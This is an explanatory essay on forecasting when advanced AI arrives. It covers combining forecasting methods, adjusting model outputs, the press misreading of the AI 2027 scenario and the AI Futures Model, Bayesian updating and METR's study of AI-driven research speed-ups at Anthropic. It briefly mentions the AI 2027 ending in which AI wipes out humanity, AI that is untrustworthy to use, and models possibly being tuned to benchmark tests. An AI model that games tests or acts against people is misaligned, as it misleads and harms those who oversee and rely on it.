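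Each forecaster gives the three methods weights that add up to 1, and the overall curve is

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + w₃F₃(t)

For instance, with weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, and chances of 60%, 50% and 30% that AC arrives by the end of 2028, the combined chance is 50%. Forecasts from several people can be averaged in the same way. The group put the most weight on the speed-up because its value at AC is less uncertain than the task length or revenue at that point.

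The three methods gave similar dates for AC, which surprised the group. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the parameters without working out the results, and he became slightly more confident when they agreed. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but weaker than agreement between three independent forecasts, because all three methods share the same assumptions about computing power, staff and automation, and one person chose all the inputs. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the three-input model before setting his speed-up parameters.

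The August revision also corrected two simplifications. Better algorithms now take effect only after the company has trained a new AI with them, which makes very fast progress after AC less likely. The model also no longer assumes that humans would make progress at today's pace without AI. AI already contributes to that pace, and ignoring this had made AC look closer than it should.

### Why median inputs need not give the median date

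With a single uncertain input, a forecaster can find the median date without a simulation by setting that input to its median, provided that raising the input always moves the date in the same direction.

When a model has several inputs, setting each to its median can give a date far from the median date. Suppose AC arrives in 2028 if nothing goes wrong, but there are three independent obstacles, each with a 30% chance of adding five years. Each obstacle is probably absent, so the median inputs include none and give 2028. But all three are absent in only 34% of runs (0.7³). Exactly one is present in another 44%, so the median date is 2033.

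Davidson's model may be a real example. According to the AI Futures Project, the model has AGI arriving in 2040 with the settings Davidson chose. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045 from a Monte Carlo analysis, even though that figure leaves out runs in which AGI hadn't arrived by 2100. Some of the gap could come from differences between model versions, or from Davidson's settings not being exact medians.

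A single run on median inputs also hides how much outcomes vary. With Lifland's median inputs to the December 2025 model, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the last if only research taste improved. But in 38% of the simulations, successive doublings got faster. Anyone looking only at the median run would have concluded that AI could not set off an accelerating loop through better research taste alone.

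The same problem arises when a forecaster adds the medians of successive stages. On AXRP, Lifland said that his medians for AC and TED-AI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. Both waits have long right tails, and a long delay in either stage makes TED-AI late. If two independent stages each had a constant yearly chance of finishing and a median length of 10 years, their combined median would be about 24 years. The safe method is to add the stage lengths within each simulation run and then take the median of the totals.

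### From the model's output to a forecast

The curve a simulation produces, called the model output, is the right forecast only if the model includes everything that matters and the input distributions are sound. A forecaster who doubts either condition adjusts the curve to get an all-things-considered forecast, which is what they actually believe.

In August 2026, with Brendan Halstead's inputs, the model gave AC a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. The cuts roughly double the chance that AC won't have arrived by January 2035. If AC hasn't arrived by January 2030, its chance of arriving in the following five years is about two-thirds in the model output and one half in Halstead's forecast.

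One way to interpret Halstead's cuts is as a one-in-eight chance that something outside the model delays AC beyond 2035. Multiplying the model's figures by seven eighths gives 61% and 79%, almost exactly his numbers. He did not describe his reasoning this way, but readers can use the calculation to judge whether he adjusted too much or too little.

He saw reasons for both earlier and later dates than the model produced. He expected more investment in AI than the model assumed, and early test results suggested that AI's research taste was already close to human level, which made human-level coding seem nearer too. The reasons for a later date were that capable but careless or untrustworthy AI might be hard to use without human coders, and that the model could be wrong in ways nobody had noticed.

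Eli Lifland makes opposite adjustments for different milestones. In December 2025 he moved the model's median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, because he was worried about mistakes in the model and a shortage of good training data. He had also chosen a later date than the model in April 2025, when its median for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and his was 2030. He later thought his own date looked better. By August 2026 he still moved AC later to allow for unknown mistakes, but by less than he had with the April 2025 model, because the new model had been tested more.

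Lifland's median for TED-AI, however, was about a year and a half earlier than the model's in January 2026, according to AI Futures Project. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the design and production of chips, or the economy as a whole. Lifland thinks these speedups would matter most in the runs where software alone doesn't produce rapid progress. In December he had raised the chance of getting from AC to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, but the chance of doing so within one year only from 26% to 30%.

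Halstead dealt with the same omission inside the simulation. He gave each run a maximum time from AC to TED-AI, drawn with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, to allow for steps that can't be rushed. These limits are still a matter of judgement, but other people can see the exact rule and replace it with their own.

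Kokotajlo adjusts the model's output less. In December 2025 he kept the model's median and widened his distribution on both sides. In August 2026 he moved AC one month earlier than the model output and slightly narrowed the curve. The earlier date reflected a separate estimate based on *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AC arrives about 1.75 years after the scenario's publication in April 2025. If the world is moving at 75% of the scenario's speed, AC would arrive 1.75 / 0.75 = 2.3 years after publication, in mid-2027.

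### Does the model still matter?

If forecasters guess most of a model's inputs and then change its output when it feels wrong, they may end up with the date they would have chosen without the model. Critics of the April 2025 model made a similar complaint. The 21-year range that METR found for one parameter makes the complaint more serious, because a modeller could reach almost any date by choosing that parameter's value.

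The AI Futures Project accepts that only some of its model's inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It replies that people who forecast without a model make the same guesses less visibly. Writing them down lets others see which ones matter and substitute their own. The group also argues that so many considerations are hard to combine in one's head, and that extrapolating trends with numbers has probably worked better than intuition alone. On AXRP, Lifland said that relying on intuition is unavoidable until forecasters agree on which trend to extrapolate and what level of it would count as AC.

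The reply about openness is convincing but incomplete, because a decorative model could also be open. A better test is whether the forecasters change their minds when the model's output surprises them, and there is good evidence that they do. Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2035 to 2032 in late 2024, partly because an early version of the timelines model produced shorter timelines than he had expected. In November 2025 he moved it from 2033 to 2035 after seeing interim results from the AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that the model's results conflicted with his intuition and that he was mostly following the model.

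Faults in a model can also mislead the people who use it. In December 2025 the group reported that its median for full coding automation was three to five years later than in April, mainly because it had improved how it modelled automated research. The older model didn't account for diminishing returns to software research, and it contained a bug that exaggerated how much early AI would speed up research. It's also unclear whether Kokotajlo was right to trust the newer model over his intuition. By August 2026 his median for AC had moved from late 2029 to November 2027, back towards the earlier dates that his intuition had favoured.

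The size of the adjustment also matters. In 2023, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* used predictions that superforecasters and experts had made in a forecasting tournament as inputs to Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. The table compares the results with the probabilities the same groups gave when asked directly.

| Chance of transformative AI by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
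|---|---|---|
| Model output with the group's inputs | 53% | 65% |
| Direct answer | 3.75% | 16% |

The superforecasters' direct answer was about one fourteenth of the model's figure. Someone who holds both views must think either that the model leaves out an enormous obstacle or that one of the answers is badly wrong. The model then has almost no influence on the final probability, though comparing the answers reveals a disagreement that needs explaining. Halstead's 60% for 2030 is six sevenths of the model's 70%, so most of his forecast still comes from the simulation, and anyone who disagrees with it can start by examining his inputs.

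## What to publish with a forecast, and how headlines misread it

The best-documented case of a misreported timelines forecast began with *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over coding during 2027 and becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at every mental task, by about the end of that year. Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027 when they started work in 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story for a general audience, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the group kept the 2027 date because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would be annoying. The other authors' medians were later, in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

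On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model. The model's website opened with a single run that used Lifland's median for every input. Early in January several newspapers reported that the group had delayed its forecast. On 27 January the group replied with a list of the newspapers' mistakes.

| Mistake | Publications, according to the group |
|---|---|
| Implying that the group had been confident of 2027 | Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
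| Comparing the old most likely year with the new model's run on median inputs | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median | Washington Post |
| Treating the website's default run, with Lifland's inputs, as Kokotajlo's view | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

Some headlines turned a forecast about AI's abilities into a date for human extinction, which the new model does not give. Inc claimed in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. Humanity dies out in only one of the scenario's two endings, and that happens in 2030. The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left", and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) had a heading about the "Timeline for Humanity's End".

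The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* was more careful and noted that the date was missing. But it compared 2027, the old "most likely year" for automated coding, with the new model's "2030s", and gave 2034 as the revised date for superintelligence. This comparison can show a delay even if nobody has changed their mind. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2027 and his median was 2028, so comparing the two would have shown a one-year delay on the day of publication. The article also quotes Kokotajlo saying that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published.

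The 2034 date evidently came from the website's default run. The Independent credited it to the model, so the group's complaint about attribution seems a little harsh in that case. Inc, however, presented it as Kokotajlo's own forecast, which it wasn't. It wasn't Lifland's either, since he put his median for superintelligence at about 2036 in an AXRP interview recorded early in 2026.

The correct comparison uses the same person, milestone and statistic on both dates. For Kokotajlo and AGI it looks like this:

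| | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely year | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Median | 2028 | December 2030 |

Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI moved by one or two years, and his median moved by two or three. Lifland recalled on AXRP that Kokotajlo still saw about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, which few readers of the January headlines would have guessed.

The newspapers did have a basis for reporting a delay, though. The AI Futures Project wrote in December that the old model, run on median inputs, had given 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, and that the new one gave 2032. It described this as a shift of three to five years in "our median". That phrase hid a smaller change in Lifland's own median, which had been later than the old model's and moved only from 2030 for a superhuman coder to mid-2032 for the slightly easier Automated Coder (AC).

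The group accepts some of the blame. It calls comparing the mode with the median wrong "but tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or new modes very prominently. It has since changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs. Lifland thinks the title *AI 2027* also led people to focus on the year more than the authors had expected.

The correct figures had been public since April 2025, when Lifland and Jurkovic published a table of model outputs with their own forecasts underneath. Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to after 2050, and Jurkovic's was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2040. In November 2025 the authors also added a note to the scenario's introduction saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. But the table was in a supplement to a scenario with 2027 in its title. A forecast's table should appear wherever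 people first see the forecast.

### What a usable report states

A report that guards against these mistakes needs eight things:

- The milestone, and the test for its arrival. In January 2026, automated coding, superintelligence and the end of humanity got mixed up in the headlines.
- The date of the forecast. AXRP released its interview with Lifland in August 2026, but the medians in it were from January. In April, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for AC had moved more than a year earlier.
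- The condition, such as no deliberate slowdown.
- The probability of arrival by at least three fixed years. Nobody can mistake "20% by the end of 2027" for a mode or a median.
- The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. When a critic in *comments on ai 2027* objected to the model's assumptions about progress after 2028, the reply was that they hardly affected the mode or median, and that a 90th percentile after 2050 already allowed for such doubts.
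- The never mass, even if the forecaster puts it at zero.
- The model output next to the all-things-considered forecast, with the name of the person who chose the inputs.
- A log of changes, with reasons. Lifland and Jurkovic's table has a small example, a note that they changed one 90th percentile from 2050 to "after 2050" four days after publication.

Here is the list filled in for an invented forecaster, Ana Ruiz.

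The milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Three named outside evaluators must agree that the system, after three months of preparation, could fully automate 95% of the jobs that people in the United States do remotely. The arrival date is the day the developer first had the system, even if the evaluators agree later.

Date of forecast: 1 December 2026.

Condition: no deliberate slowdown by governments or AI companies. The forecast does allow for wars, financial crashes and chip shortages.

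| | Model output, with Ruiz's inputs | Ruiz's all-things-considered forecast |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 24% | 20% |
| By the end of 2030 | 46% | 38% |
| By the end of 2035 | 74% | 62% |
| By the end of 2050 | 97% | 85% |
| 10th percentile | 2027 | 2027 |
| Median | 2031 | 2032 |
| 90th percentile | 2042 | 2060 |
| Never | 0% | 6% |

Ruiz makes the adjustment because she gives her model a weight of 80%. She gives the other 20% to the possibility that the model leaves out something basic. In that case, she thinks TED-AI has a 37% chance of arriving by the end of 2050 and a 30% chance of never arriving.

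| Date | By the end of 2030 | Median | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | 30% | 2035 | First forecast, which allows for slowdowns |
| 1 December 2026 | 34% | 2034 | AI completed long software projects that she had expected in mid-2027 |
| 1 December 2026 | 38% | 2032 | The forecast now assumes no deliberate slowdown |

Readers can check that these numbers agree. The figure for 2050 is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 37% = 85%, and the never mass is 0.2 × 30% = 6%. The median falls between 2030, when the curve is at 38%, and 2035, when it is at 62%. The never mass is below 10%, so a 90th percentile exists.

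The log has two rows for the same day because Ruiz made two different changes. The new evidence moved her median by one year, and the new condition moved it by two. Someone who saw only the medians would wrongly think she had become three years more optimistic about the technology in three months.

### A forecast that assumes full speed

Ruiz's last change copies the AI Futures Project, which since August 2026 has forecast only progress "as fast as is technically feasible". The project considers this more informative than weighing various degrees of slowdown.

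Nobody recorded how much each earlier forecast allowed for slowdowns, so it's impossible to say exactly how much of any change across August 2026 comes from the new condition. The group's charts still show the forecasts from before and after that month as one continuous line. An entry like Ruiz's, which gives the forecast on both the old basis and the new one, would have shown how much the new condition changed the forecast.

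In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), calls for delaying superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. The group recommends this slowdown but leaves it out of its forecast, so a reader who wants to know when the milestone will actually arrive has to account for it separately.

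That takes three more estimates: the chance s of a slowdown, the year b at the end of which it would begin, and the number of years d by which it would delay everything that hasn't happened yet. If F is the full-speed curve, the curve for actual arrival is the same as F up to year b. After that it is

F*(t) = (1 − s) × F(t) + s × F(b), for the first d years after b

F*(t) = (1 − s) × F(t) + s × F(t − d), for later years

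The slowdown prevents any new arrivals during the first d years after b, so the curve stays at F(b) for that period. Ruiz gives a 25% chance of a slowdown that begins at the end of 2028 and delays arrival by five years.

| By the end of | Full speed | With the slowdown | Actual arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2030 | 38% | 20% | 34% |
| 2035 | 62% | 38% | 56% |
| 2050 | 85% | 80% | 84% |
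| Median | 2032 | 2037 | 2034 |

The correction is largest in the early 2030s and almost disappears by 2050. A pension fund with obligations in 2032 needs to apply it to Ruiz's full-speed forecast, while someone preparing for arrival by 2028 can use the forecast as it stands.

Governments are more likely to intervene if AI is advancing alarmingly fast, so a real slowdown would probably remove more of the early arrivals than this calculation does. A permanent ban would add to the probability assigned to "never". A forecaster may be able to calculate the delay instead of guessing it. Since August, the AI Futures Model has explicitly simulated the training of the leading AI, partly so that the group can estimate the effects of a policy that reduced the computing power available for AI development.

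### Words such as "likely"

Numbers rarely fit in a headline, and many readers remember a word better than a percentage. One reader of the January clarification suggested that the group use "words of estimative probability", a fixed vocabulary in which each expression stands for a stated range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses such a vocabulary, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. A fixed vocabulary also avoids false precision, since hardly anyone can tell a 62% belief from a 65% one.

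A verbal probability scale only works for readers who know it. A newspaper will copy a word from the scale without its definition, and its readers will supply their own. Some words hardly commit the forecaster to anything. The Independent's sentence that AI "could" learn to code autonomously in the 2030s would be true whether the chance were 5% or 95%.

"Most likely" is the worst of these expressions for a timeline, because the most likely year can still be improbable. Ruiz gives 2028, her most likely year, only about a 10% chance. A journalist could accurately write that she considers 2028 the most likely year for TED-AI, and most readers would conclude that she expects it that year.

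A probability word is useful next to a number, as in Adamczewski's "unlikely (20%)". If there is room for only one, the number is safer, and "a 38% chance by the end of 2030" is short enough for a headline.

### A scenario beside the curve

The curve doesn't describe how the milestone would come about, which is the main reason to write a scenario as well. Kokotajlo and colleagues found that working through the whole story made them notice questions they had missed. For example, they tried for some time to write an ending in which humanity slows down long enough to make AI safe even if that proves very difficult. Lifland said on AXRP that they couldn't make the necessary politics realistic, and that this was worth knowing. A detailed story also gives critics specific claims to dispute, lets people check later who was right, and attracts readers. Lifland put the attention *AI 2027* received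 at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

Each added detail makes the whole story less probable. The story had to give its fictional AI particular goals, and Lifland recalled giving that choice perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

Choosing the most probable event at every step doesn't solve this. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening each month. In any one month it probably won't happen, so a writer who always picks the most likely option will never include it. But the chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%, so the writer's story would be unusually calm.

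A scenario is also harder to revise than a median, which a forecaster can change in a minute. Lifland said that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. This was one reason the group published a story set a year before its lead author's median.

AI 2027 has two endings, partly to avoid seeming too confident. They show uncertainty about whether things go well or badly, but not about the date, because they split only after AI has started to improve itself in 2027. Two stories with different dates would have shown the uncertainty about timing that the newspapers missed.

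Forecasters should also label each story with its percentile. Alexander suggested reading *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which is the 20th percentile counting from early to late. Ruiz could set one story in 2028, labeled "20% chance of arrival this early or earlier", and another in 2045, with a 20% chance of arrival later than that or never. A reader who saw both would be much less likely to mistake either date for Ruiz's prediction.

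Readers can also mistake a year in a title for a forecast. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, explain that *AI 2040: Plan A* is a proposal and not a prediction. But someone who sees only that title and *AI 2027* could conclude that the group's forecast has slipped by thirteen years.

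## Updating as time passes and evidence arrives

### When nothing arrives

A forecaster has to revise a curve even if they learn nothing except that the milestone still hasn't arrived. As in the calculation of yearly risk, the years that have passed drop out and the remaining probability is scaled up to 1. If nothing has arrived by the end of year s, the new curve for any later year t is

F(t | T > s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

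The table applies this to Cotra's August 2022 curve for transformative AI (TAI).

| By the end of | As of August 2022 | If no TAI by the end of 2030 | If no TAI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 35% | 24% | 0% |
| 2040 | 50% | 41% | 23% |
| 2050 | 60% | 53% | 38% |
| Median | 2040 | about 2047 | after 2050 |

The new median in the third column is the year when the old curve reaches 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.85, or 57.5%. That year is 2048 with straight lines between Cotra's points and 2046 with the smooth hump.

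In August 2022 the median was 18 years away. In January 2031, more than eight years later, it would still be about 17 years away. A newspaper could report this as a seven-year delay, although the whole change follows from the original forecast. With a constant yearly risk, the median never gets any closer, so someone who always says that AI is twenty years away may simply believe in a constant yearly risk of 3.4%.

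The same thing happens over months when a curve is steep. Halstead's August 2026 curve for the Automated Coder (AC) gave a 10% chance of arrival by January 2027 and had its median in January 2029. If he had learned nothing after August except that AC hadn't arrived by January 2027, his median would have moved six months, to the middle of 2029, after less than five months of waiting.

If time passes and AI has not arrived, that alone can move a percentile later or leave it almost unchanged, but it can never move it earlier. A forecaster whose dates move earlier must have learned something else.

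### Learning the yearly risk from failure

The formula above needs a starting curve. Someone without one could try to estimate the yearly chance of AGI from the long record of failure to build it. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined a person isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that began the field of AI. Each year this person hears how much effort went into AI research and that nobody has yet built AGI, which Davidson defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as any human. Davidson asked what chance this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

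The simplest answer uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assume at the start that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next trial is 1 / (n + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of sixteen more failures was

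65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

and the chance of AGI by 2036 was therefore about 20%.

Before any failures, this rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is too high. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, the scientists at Dartmouth should then have expected AGI within ten years with 91% probability. If each day counts as a trial, they should have given 99.7% to the first year alone. Counting days instead of years hardly changes the 20% for 2036, because by 2020 there are enough failures to outweigh that choice. But the 20% is still too high, because the rule starts by assuming that AGI would probably be easy.

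Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability of 1/X, where the forecaster chooses X. In his preferred version, after n years without success, the chance of success is 1 / (X + n) in the next year and m / (X + n + m − 1) over the next m years. Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2.

| Chance in the first year (1957) | Yearly risk in 2021 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 20% |
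| 1/50 | 0.9% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 0.1% | 1.5% |

Davidson settled on 1/300 after looking at how long other achievements took, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He found it hard to justify anything above 1/50 or below 1/3000. The forecaster can also choose how fast to learn from failure. In an example from Epoch AI, someone starts at 1/100 and sees a hundred failures. Davidson's preferred setting lowers the probability to 1/200, while a setting for much slower learning lowers it only to 1/110.

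Treating each calendar year as one trial is also odd, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in total research effort, or in the computing power used to train the largest systems. Both quantities were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain many more trials. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8% with research effort and to 15% with computing power. He weighted each of the three versions at 30% and put the last 10% on AGI being impossible, for a combined probability of about 8%. Other inputs he found plausible produced results from 1% to 18%.

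The table shows that years of failure barely change the forecast of anyone who expected a hard problem. Sixty-four years without success reduce a yearly probability of 1/300 only to 1/364, and six more, up to the end of 2026, reduce it to 1/370. Davidson concluded that a very low forecast for 2036 would have to come from beliefs held before AI research began, not from the lack of success since. He meant the result as a starting point, to be updated on other evidence. Epoch AI thought in 2022 that the method's near-term probabilities were too high because they ignored how far the AI of the time was from AGI. In late 2026, ignoring the current state of AI makes them too low.

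### Evidence and Bayes' rule

Most evidence is less clear-cut than arrival or non-arrival. An AI might pass a test two years earlier than expected, or a company might cut its spending on chips. A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much such news should change the forecast. For each hypothesis about the arrival date, the forecaster multiplies the old credence by the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true. The forecaster then divides each product by the sum of the products, so that the new credences add up to 1.

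Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 gives a milestone a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 35% chance of arriving from 2031 to 2040, and a 40% chance of arriving later or never. Then an index of AI abilities shows by far the fastest year of progress on record. The forecaster thinks such a year had a 30% chance if the milestone arrives by 2030, 10% if it arrives from 2031 to 2040, and 4% if it arrives later or never.

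| Arrival | Old credence | Likelihood | Product | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 25% | 0.30 | 0.075 | 60% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 35% | 0.10 | 0.035 | 28% |
| Later or never | 40% | 0.04 | 0.016 | 13% |

If the probability is spread evenly within each period, the median moves from 2038 to 2030. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so likelihoods of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.004 would give the same result. Even if evidence fits early arrival very well, it doesn't favor early over late arrival when both make it equally likely.

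The forecaster may also suspect that companies have learned to train their models for the index's tests, in which case a record year had a 10% chance whatever the arrival date. If the forecaster gives that possibility a 50% chance, the likelihood of a record year given early arrival is the average of 0.30 and 0.10, or 0.20. The other two likelihoods become 0.10 and 0.07. The new credences are then 44%, 31% and 25%, and the median moves only to 2032.

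The likelihoods are judgements too, and a forecaster can judge them more honestly by writing them down before seeing the evidence. Ryan Greenblatt came close to this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He said his timelines would shorten radically if AI were as useful to Anthropic as getting four hours of work from its technical staff in every hour, and he explained why he thought it very unlikely that AI was already that useful. If he were later persuaded that it was, readers would know roughly what to expect from his next forecast.

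#### Good news that moves the date later

How a forecast should change depends on how the evidence compares with what the forecaster expected. In his August 2025 update for Redwood Research, for example, Greenblatt moved his dates later even though AI progress had sped up. By METR's measurements, the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every 210 days historically and about every 135 days in 2025.

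Greenblatt had started the year thinking that progress might be much faster still. Companies were greatly expanding a training method that rewards models for solving problems, and he could imagine AI completing eight-hour tasks by the summer. That didn't happen, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, was no great leap either. He cut his chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and his chance by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He accepted that the year had also made a fast and steady trend more believable, which was a reason to raise the 2033 estimate, but he thought the lack of a leap outweighed it. A reader asked whether he was making too much of a single model that OpenAI might have designed to be cheap. Like the doubt about the index, this one would shrink the update.

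#### Stating the change as a ratio of odds

Greenblatt's two changes, of ten and five percentage points, are hard to compare. Odds make it easier, because Bayes' rule for a yes-or-no question, such as arrival by a fixed year, is a single multiplication:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the milestone arrives by a given year, divided by its probability if it doesn't. Dividing the new odds by the old ones therefore gives the likelihood ratio the forecaster must have assigned to all the new evidence together.

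| Forecast | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, TAI by 2036 (2020 to 2022) | 15% | 35% | 3.1 |
| Greenblatt, automated AI research by the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.53 |
| Greenblatt, automated AI research by the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% | 0.82 |
| Invented example, arrival by 2030 | 25% | 60% | 4.4 |
| The same example with doubts about the index | 25% | 44% | 2.4 |

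Cotra treated two years of news as about three times as likely if TAI would arrive by 2036 as if it wouldn't. Greenblatt treated the events of 2025 as nearly twice as likely if arrival would not come by 2029 as if it would, but the same ratio for arrival by 2033 was only about 1.2. A rise from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, although on a chart it looks no bigger than a rise from 50% to 51%, which increases them by only about 4%.

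### Re-estimating the inputs

A forecaster with a model can change its inputs instead. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It gave four main reasons:

- The group switched to a new version of METR's measurements of task length.
- It added results for three new models: Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
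- Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time in which task length doubles from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo lowered the task length that AI would need for AC from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The first two reasons are largely the evidence for the third, so counting all three separately would overstate the case for an earlier date. The fourth rests on one man's impression of one model, and it changes the level of capability required, while the other three change how fast AI is approaching that level.

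A simplified calculation gives a rough estimate of each change's effect. METR's record for the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was about 1.5 hours that April. The calculation uses a working year of 2,000 hours and assumes that every doubling of task length takes the same amount of time.

| Inputs | Doublings left | Months left |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year tasks, 5.5 months per doubling | 12.0 | 66 |
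| Three-year tasks, 4 months per doubling | 12.0 | 48 |
| One-year tasks, 5.5 months per doubling | 10.4 | 57 |
| One-year tasks, 4 months per doubling | 10.4 | 42 |

The faster doubling alone moves the forecast 18 months earlier, and the lower requirement alone moves it 9 months earlier. Together they move it 24 months rather than 27, because the lower requirement leaves fewer doublings to speed up. The real model gives earlier dates because its later doublings usually take less time. Even so, most of the change probably came from the measured trend and a smaller part from the impression.

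The group also mentioned evidence that wasn't one of the inputs. Some researchers at AI companies were still predicting, in private as well as in public, that AI would soon automate AI research. The group gave these predictions some weight because if nobody at those companies had expected AC by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it. It didn't give them much weight, because many other researchers expected later dates.

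### Filtering simulated runs

Sometimes the new evidence concerns something the model calculates, such as how much AI is speeding up research by a certain month, so the forecaster has no single input to change. The forecaster can instead keep the simulated runs that match the observation, discard the rest, and count the arrival dates in the runs that remain. This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood of 1 for runs that match and 0 for runs that don't.

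The forecast from the three-input model for AC can be updated by keeping only the runs that match a new measurement. Its nine runs combined coding speed-ups of 1.5, 2 and 3 in August 2026 with doubling times of 4, 5 and 7 months. Suppose a measurement in mid-November 2026 shows that AI is making coders at least four times faster. Only two runs reach that level by then, at 4.4 and 4.03. Both started at 3, with doubling times of 4 and 5 months, and they reach AC in September and December 2027. The chance of AC by the end of 2027 therefore rises from 22% to 100%. The weakness of this method is that the new forecast can rest on very few runs. If the measurement had shown a speed-up of at least 4.1, only one run would have been left.

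A real simulation has thousands of runs, so chance matters much less. But the runs that match a surprising observation are always ones in which several inputs took extreme values together. The forecast then depends on how the model behaves at those values, which its builders will have given less attention than ordinary ones.

### METR's report on Anthropic

The AI Futures Project had to deal with such an observation in November 2026. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the 5th, after the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff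 numbers and the use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Measurement | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
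|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

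METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw early signs of such contributions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

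Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Without that evidence, an outside forecaster can't estimate how probable it would be under early or late arrival, and can only estimate how likely METR would be to reach this conclusion if it were false.

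METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply accept what Anthropic tells it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and wrote that a survey of the company's staff was little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. METR took no payment for the November study. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

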